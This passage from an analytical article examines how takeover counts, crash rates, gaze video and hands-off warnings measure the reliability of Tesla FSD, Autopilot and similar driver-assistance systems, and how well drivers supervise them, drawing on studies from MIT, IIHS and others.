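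InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* shows that a takeover count can miss situations that needed the driver. During the streak, the owner, David Moss, posted a video of the car driving over a large pothole and through a do-not-enter sign. In the model, the sign was such a situation, but the driver did not act, so the takeover count stayed at zero. Other owners have found ways to end a drive without ending the streak, such as unbuckling the seatbelt or pressing the park button while moving. An analyst who counts only braking, steering and cancel presses would miss those takeovers too.

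Takeover rates among ordinary owners are weak evidence of how often a system makes errors, especially where the rates have fallen over time. Controlled tests of one system produce takeover rates that are much better evidence of whether an update helped.

### How many event-free miles are enough

A long drive without a takeover seems like strong evidence of reliability, but it only rules out fairly high failure rates. If failures are independent and happen at a constant rate, the probability of seeing none in a given distance is:

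probability of no failures = exp(−failure rate × miles)

To find the highest failure rate consistent with a run of failure-free miles, a researcher sets the probability of seeing no failures to 5 percent. The rate multiplied by the miles then equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. This gives the rule of three, which sets the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate at 3 divided by the number of failure-free miles. Showing with 95 percent confidence that failures are rarer than one per 2,000 miles therefore takes 6,000 miles without a failure.

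| Goal: show that events are rarer than | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| One per 2,000 miles, close to the tracker's figure for version 14 | 6,000 |
| One per 685,390 miles, the rate of minor collisions in Teslas driven by hand with active safety features | 2.1 million |
| One per 2.03 million miles, the rate of major collisions in the same cars | 6.1 million |

If one event occurs during the test, the multiplier rises from 3 to about 4.7, so the last goal would take 9.6 million miles. Strictly, the miles must also come from one software version, because an update could introduce new failures.

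Tesla reports more than 793,000 miles of testing with company drivers in eight European countries, with no collisions caused by FSD's performance. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as one per 264,000 miles. A fleet with the same minor-collision rate as manually driven Teslas in North America would average 1.2 minor collisions over that distance, and would have none about 31 percent of the time. The result is consistent with a system that is much safer than a human driver, about as safe, or somewhat less safe. A count of zero is also easier to achieve because Tesla excludes collisions that it attributes to other causes, while the manual rate includes every collision regardless of fault.

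The rule is not valid for a drive chosen because it had no interventions. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) presents a coast-to-coast drive of more than 2,700 miles by Moss, part of a streak of over 12,000 miles at the time, as a demonstration of the system's reliability. If Tesla had picked the driver and the trip in advance, 2,700 miles would put the upper limit at one intervention per 900 miles. But long streaks attract attention because they are long. If every owner had to intervene once per 2,000 miles on average, about one in 400 would still drive any given 12,000 miles without intervening, and many thousands of owners would produce dozens of such streaks.

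The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If drivers act in only half of the situations that need them, 6,000 miles without a takeover show only that such situations are rarer than one per 1,000 miles. Repeating the same easy route adds little evidence, since the car may never meet the conditions in which it fails.

### What crash rates add

Crashes are less ambiguous than takeovers, and some companies publish crash figures. Over a recent twelve months in North America, Teslas with FSD engaged drove 9.48 billion miles and had 1,579 major collisions, or one per 6.0 million miles, according to Tesla Mag. Teslas driven manually with active safety features had about three times as many per mile. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any time in the five seconds before impact. A crash eight seconds after a driver takes over would fall outside this window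 but inside the 30-second window of the US reporting order.

These figures describe the car and its supervising driver together. A system that makes many errors can have a low crash rate if drivers catch nearly all of them. Roth divides an earlier Tesla figure of 5.3 million miles per major crash by the tracker's 1,950 miles per critical disengagement and gets about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major crash. Running a red light at an empty junction counts as critical but rarely ends in a crash, and the volunteers may drive differently from other owners, so the ratio does not show that drivers prevented 2,700 crashes for each one that occurred.

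The comparison group matters as much as the crash count. Interstates carried 26 percent of US driving in 2021 but had only 10 percent of the crashes (Cicchino 2024, *Convenience or safety system?*), so crashes were about three times as frequent per mile on other roads. A system used only on interstates would look about three times as safe as driving on other roads even if it had no effect.

Tesla now separates its figures by road type, but it acknowledges in the European dossier that they do not account for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman calls the November 2025 edition of the company's safety report marketing and objects that its average for US drivers covers a much older fleet. Tesla itself says this average relies on uncertain assumptions, because NHTSA estimates that 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32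 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police. Comparison with other Teslas avoids both problems, though drivers may still choose to use FSD when conditions are easier.

The road mix also changes between editions. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that the non-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36 to 42 percent in about a year, which alone would raise the overall crash rate.

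Cicchino, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), instead compared Nissan Rogues with and without ProPILOT Assist, and BMWs with and without Driving Assistant Plus, both partial automation systems. She used police-reported crashes from 17 US states between 2013 and 2022 and estimated mileage from odometer readings. She counted only the types of crash that steering and speed control might prevent, and adjusted for the driver's age and gender, the state and the car's other safety features.

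BMWs with the system did not have significantly fewer lane-departure crashes than BMWs with lane departure prevention alone. Nissans with ProPILOT Assist did better than those without it (see table).

| Crash type | Road | Crash rate with ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | Motorways and other limited-access roads | 26% lower |
| Rear-end | Speed limit of 35 mph or less | 43% lower |
| Lane departure | Limited-access roads | 25% lower |
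| Lane departure | Speed limit of 35 mph or less | 31% lower |

The difference was larger on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system, than on motorways, where they do. If the system had caused the difference, it should have been largest on motorways. On limited-access roads in the dark, the lane-departure rate was 43 percent lower, but cars with ProPILOT Assist also generally had better headlights. Cicchino concludes that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The slow-road comparison makes her study persuasive, because the motorway data alone would have suggested that the system caused a reduction of a quarter.

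Other studies she reviews found similar results. Insurance claims for the same models fell with automatic emergency braking but did not fall further when partial automation was added. IIHS cautions that low-speed bumps make up much of the claims data and could hide a benefit on motorways. However, a comparison limited to motorways found no meaningful difference in crash risk between GM cars with and without Super Cruise.

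A study by MITRE, a US research organisation, had a more favourable result. It combined police-reported crashes with manufacturers' equipment records and found significantly fewer relevant injury crashes in cars with lane centering. It covers newer vehicles and looks at injuries, which may explain part of the disagreement. Like Cicchino's data, however, the equipment records don't show whether the driver had switched the system on, so neither study can separate the effect of using it from the effect of buying a better-equipped car. Separating them would require records of engagement for every car, including the many that never crash.

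## What takeover frequency shows about driver oversight

A driver who rarely takes over may be paying less attention to the road than one who takes over often, but the number of takeovers also depends on how often the car needs help and how cautious the driver is. The model used above to separate system errors from unneeded takeovers also applies to drivers. The table shows four invented drivers, with every figure per 1,000 engaged miles.

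| Driver | Situations that need the driver | Caught | Missed | Unneeded takeovers | Total takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 40 | 4 | 36 | 1 | 5 |

Takeover frequency alone does not show how well a driver supervises the system. Drivers A and B have the same takeover rate, but A catches every situation that needs a takeover and B misses half of them. Drivers C and D both take over rarely. D is complacent and misses nine situations in ten, while C has an easy road and supervises it perfectly.

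Coding the reasons for takeovers doesn't solve the problem. Even if annotators correctly exclude every unneeded takeover, driver B still has 20 justified takeovers and driver A has 10, so B looks more watchful. The difference between them shows only in the situations where they should have taken over but didn't.

### Functional vigilance in the MIT Autopilot data

In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT used disengagements to judge how well drivers supervised Autopilot. They filmed Tesla drivers, who used Autopilot for 34.8 percent of their miles, and annotated 18,928 disengagements. For each one, annotators decided whether there was a "tricky situation", meaning road conditions that could in theory lead to a crash. If there was, they judged whether the driver had anticipated it or responded in time.

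The annotators found 8,729 tricky situations and rated the driver "functionally vigilant" in all of them. Several people annotated each situation until they agreed.

The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, a critical article by the journalist Edward Niedermeyer, quotes a definition of functional vigilance as the ability to notice critical signals and to choose when and where to switch from driving to supervising. This is broader than watching the road, so a driver who checks a phone on an empty motorway but takes over well before a difficult junction could count as vigilant.

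*MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, reports that drivers anticipated 90.6 percent of the situations and responded in time to 4.5 percent, with the other 4.9 percent classed as "other". It reports no slow or missing responses. The summary counts 8,682 situations instead of 8,729, a difference too small to matter. The "other" category matters more, because the claim that drivers were vigilant in every case depends on counting all of its roughly 425 events as vigilant.

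Fridman and colleagues concluded that drivers' trust in Autopilot did not noticeably weaken their supervision. Rei's summary gives two possible explanations, that drivers learn the system's limits by using it and that they meet tricky situations often enough to stay wary. If the annotated disengagements came from all the Autopilot miles, drivers met one such situation about every 13 miles. A Slashdot commenter who reported taking part in the study had learned that Autopilot handled some places badly, such as the crest of a rise, and attributed many disengagements to this.

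If the second explanation is right and frequent problems keep drivers alert, a better system will make them less alert. Most of the study's miles came from older Tesla hardware and software, so its results are a poor guide to the behavior of drivers whose systems go hundreds of miles without a problem.

### The situations that never enter the sample

The study has a selection problem because it includes a tricky situation only if Autopilot disengaged. If a driver looked down while the car drifted over a lane line and came back, there was no disengagement to annotate.

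The same method would score both invented drivers at 100 percent, although driver B caught only half of the situations that needed a driver. Annotators would review B's 50 takeovers, find 20 tricky situations and see that B acted in time in all 20. For driver A, they would find 10 out of 10.

Takeover counts are most likely to miss the worst failures of oversight. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) covers a 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot struck the side of a semitrailer that was turning left across its path. If a driver does nothing before such an impact, no takeover has occurred, and any disengagement in the log comes too late to count as a takeover.

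The MIT result is still useful despite the selection problem. Inattentive drivers should sometimes notice a hazard late and brake in a panic, and those events would be in the sample. Their absence from 8,729 situations is evidence that such drivers were rare in the study. By the rule of three, the true share of late responses would be below about one in 2,900, if the events were independent and the annotators recognised late responses reliably. The result is much weaker evidence about hazards that drivers never noticed, such as a short drift during a long glance at a screen.

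The high share of anticipated situations (90.6 percent) could mean that drivers were supervising closely, but some of these takeovers were probably unnecessary, made out of habit at places the driver knew.

The absence of crashes in the data is also weak evidence about driver oversight. The drivers covered 323,384 miles in total, with and without Autopilot. At the minor-collision rate Tesla reports for its manually driven cars, they would be expected to have about 0.5 minor collisions over that distance.

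Niedermeyer, writing in The Drive, also objects to how the team found its drivers. The team recruited Tesla owners through flyers, forums and word of mouth, and it screened and trained the people who borrowed cars. Niedermeyer argues that enthusiasts for the company would probably show off careful driving for the cameras. He discloses that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter and that this affected his view of the work, but his point about recruitment doesn't depend on that view. The commenter who took part said that they remembered the cameras and paid extra attention only about 1 percent of the time. The paper acknowledges that Tesla owners are unusually comfortable with technology, that the sample had no teenage drivers, and that vigilance could change over longer periods.

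Adding stretches in which the driver did not take over is a partial remedy. Wang and Zhou did this for approaches to slower vehicles, but they wanted to explain takeovers, so they did not label which of the approaches without a takeover had needed one.

### Where drivers look before they take over

Video of drivers' eyes and hands is less reassuring. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), by Morando, Gershon and colleagues, also at MIT, is based on the 290 non-critical, driver-initiated disengagements mentioned earlier. Drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with Autopilot on than after they had taken over. With Autopilot on, their most frequent and longest off-road glances went down or to the center stack, for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22 percent of these lasted more than two seconds, the time a car at 30 metres per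 second takes to cover 60 metres. With Autopilot off, the share was 4 percent, according to ScienceAlert.

Drivers did not make up for long glances away by watching the road for longer in between. Their glances at the road were about as long with Autopilot on as with it off. With Autopilot on, they also made fewer driving-related glances away from the road ahead, such as to the mirrors.

The same team's conference paper, *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, covers 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. As soon as the owners switched Autopilot on, the share of their glances downward or to the center stack rose above 18 percent, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32 percent. Both behaviors continued until the owners approached the next disengagement.

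That pattern affects how researchers should sample gaze. If drivers become more attentive as they prepare to take over, a study that codes gaze only in the last few seconds before takeovers will overestimate how well they supervise the rest of the time.

These results are compatible with those of Fridman and colleagues, because a driver can look at a phone for much of a trip and still take over in time for every hazard they notice. The 290 disengagements were selected to be non-critical, so they don't show whether long glances ever delayed a response. We also can't tell what drivers overlooked from the tricky situations, since all of them ended in a disengagement. Neither sample includes the most important case for safety, when a driver has to act but is looking away.

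### How a software update can change the takeover rate

Researchers at IIHS and MIT found a similar loss of attention in a study of 29 drivers who each had a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist for four weeks (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024, *Rinse and repeat*). In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to be handling a phone or other object, or to have both hands off the wheel, when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually.

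Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the project, so the team divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before both updates, group B between them and group C after both. Distraction with Pilot Assist increased from the first fortnight to the second in groups A and B, but was high from the start in group C.

The updates show how a takeover rate can fall without any change in the driver's behavior. After the first one, a researcher found that the steering assistance stayed on in places where it had previously dropped out, such as tunnels, curves and exits without lane lines, which would reduce system-initiated disengagements. Volvo also told the team that the updates let drivers turn the wheel harder before lane centering became inactive, which would reduce driver-initiated ones.

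Over all their driving on limited-access roads above 25 mph, with or without assistance, the groups spent 13.4, 11.8 and 22.6 percent of the time on tasks that occupied their eyes and hands. The updates may not be the cause of group C's higher figure, because the groups differed in other ways. Group C's training emphasised the benefits of the systems, while the other groups' training emphasised their limits. The team had also changed how much highway driving it required of most of group C.

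Large ratios in such studies should be checked against the amount of time involved, because even a large increase can leave hands-free driving uncommon, at least in a car that requires hands on the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, about the institute's earlier study of Pilot Assist, reports that drivers became more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. In the 2024 study, drivers in every group had both hands off for less than 1 percent of the time on these roads.

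### A month of warnings from Autopilot

Warnings offer another way to measure oversight, because the car issues them whether or not the driver takes over. Mueller and colleagues analysed the warnings that 14 people new to partial automation received during a month with a Tesla Model 3. The car judged whether the driver's hands were on the wheel by sensing small turning forces. If it detected none, it went through up to four stages:

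1. a message and a flashing blue light on the screen
2. the same message with a red icon and one short tone
3. two short tones
4. a continuous tone, after which the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive

The drivers received 3,858 warnings in 12,161 Autopilot miles, or about 317 per 1,000 miles. Ninety-eight percent ended at the first stage, usually because the driver nudged the wheel. In response to 14 percent of all warnings, the driver turned a scroll wheel on the steering wheel instead. Drivers can do either without ending assistance, so a log of disengagements would omit nearly all of these warnings.

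| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage warnings per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Length of a first-stage warning | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Time for a hands-off driver to touch the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Warnings that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The rates and times are estimates from models that allow for differences between drivers. By the fourth week, first-stage warnings were 26 percent more frequent, while escalated warnings were 64 percent less frequent. An analyst would conclude that drivers had become more attentive from the escalated warnings alone, but less attentive from the first-stage warnings alone.

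Mueller and colleagues attribute both trends to drivers learning how long they could ignore the system before its warnings escalated, and using that time for other things. From the first week to the fourth, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel around first-stage warnings rose by 33 percentage points. Off-road glances rose by 9 points, and so did activities unrelated to driving. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a warning ended.

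The evidence is mixed for the claim in the paper's abstract that drivers learned to respond more quickly. First-stage warnings became about 0.4 seconds shorter, which supports the claim, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took as long to touch it in the fourth week as in the first. Drivers may have become quicker at satisfying the sensor without becoming quicker to return their hands to the wheel.

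Lockouts also became rarer, falling from nine in the first week to four, two and one in the next three. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so the decline mostly reflects how that person adapted. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, and two of them did so within two seconds at least once. They had apparently not noticed or understood the message.

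As with the hands-off alerts in other cars, a warning is an imperfect sign of inattention. In 52 percent of the first-stage warnings with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel when the warning began. The same was true of eight of the nine lockouts in which annotators could see the hands. Those drivers may still have been inattentive, since they let the warnings continue, but the first warning alone is not evidence of that.

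The study had no comparison group without warnings, so it can't show that the warnings caused the fall in escalations. The drivers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car and may not have settled into stable habits after a month. The team analysed behaviour only around the warnings, so the results don't show how much time the drivers spent inattentive between them. The mileage figures are also inconsistent, because a mean of 653 Autopilot miles for each of 14 drivers comes to 9,142 miles, not 12,161. If the lower total is right, the overall warning rate was about a third higher.

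### Drivers who watch and still don't act

Even a perfect record of where drivers look would not show whether they will take over when needed. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised highly reliable assistance on a test track for about half an hour. At the end of the drive, the car approached a stationary dummy car or a large bag in its lane and did not respond to it. Reminders during the drive had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28 percent) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

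Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. The drivers saw it but did not understand in time that they had to act. The instructions they had received about the system's limits did not prevent the crashes.

The experiment staged a sudden failure after half an hour without one, which makes drivers more trusting than they would be in a car that often needs correction. Some may also have assumed that the researchers would not let them hit anything dangerous. Real drivers, though, can build up the same trust in the car over months of trouble-free miles. The result may therefore fit Fridman and colleagues' explanation of their own data, that drivers learn to expect problems by meeting one every few miles.

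An annotator coding a takeover therefore cannot call a driver attentive just because their eyes were on the road. A driver who looks at a slowing lorry but brakes three seconds late would pass a check of gaze alone. The annotator can detect the delay only by also recording when the lorry began to slow and when the driver acted.

### What to record beside takeovers

A study of oversight needs four more kinds of data.

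| Data | Where it comes from | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Missed situations | Road video of random assisted stretches without a takeover | Few problems from unnoticed problems |
| Intervention timing | The moment the hazard became visible and the driver's first input | Early action from late action |
| Gaze and hands | Cabin video before each event and at random moments | A supervising driver from a lucky one |
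| Warnings | Alert signals or video of the screen, with the stage reached and how the driver cleared it | Lapses that never ended assistance |

Reviewers can often label missed situations more confidently than caught ones, because the video shows what the system did. The driver needed to take over if the car ran a stop sign or crossed a lane line into traffic, but not if it slowed smoothly behind a queue.

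Reviewers need to watch more video when misses are rarer. Driver B misses 20 situations per 1,000 miles, so 150 randomly chosen miles would contain three misses on average, with a 5 percent chance of containing none. At 60 mph, those miles take two and a half hours to drive. For a driver who missed one situation per 1,000 miles, reviewers would need 3,000 miles, or 50 hours of video, to expect three misses.

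The team then has to scale up the misses it finds to account for the miles it didn't review. Suppose that reviewers check all of driver B's 50 takeovers but only 150 of the 1,000 miles, and find 20 caught situations and three missed ones. The three misses came from 15 percent of the driving, so they represent about 20 misses overall, and the estimated catch rate is 20 out of 40, or 50 percent. Without scaling, the estimate would be 20 out of 23, or 87 percent. With only three misses in the sample, the 50 percent estimate is still rough.

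The annotator should measure intervention time from when the hazard became visible, because the logged disengagement already depends on the driver's action. If the driver never acted, the annotator should record how long the hazard lasted and keep the event as "no response", as for takeover requests.

Annotators should code the driver's gaze and hands for a fixed period before each event, such as ten seconds, and in a random sample of ordinary assisted driving. The team also needs to compare the same driver with assistance off on similar roads, because people look at phones and screens when driving manually too. It should also report the share of events in which the driver's eyes were hidden. In the Autopilot study, that share was higher for escalated warnings than for first-stage ones.

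The warning rate at each stage means little without the rule that triggers the warning, because a car that waits longer before its first message will issue fewer warnings to the same driver. The software version also matters, since an update can change that rule. The cars in the Autopilot study ran twelve versions during the project, and the team did not test whether the updates affected behaviour.

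Takeover requests are initiated by the system, so drivers who are asleep or looking at a phone enter the sample just as attentive drivers do, which isn't true of driver-initiated takeovers. The Super Cruise study by Gershon and colleagues avoids this selection problem because it measures responses to takeover requests. But the red light bar alerts the driver, so those response times show how well drivers answer an alert. A driver who answers promptly may still overlook a hazard that triggers no alert.
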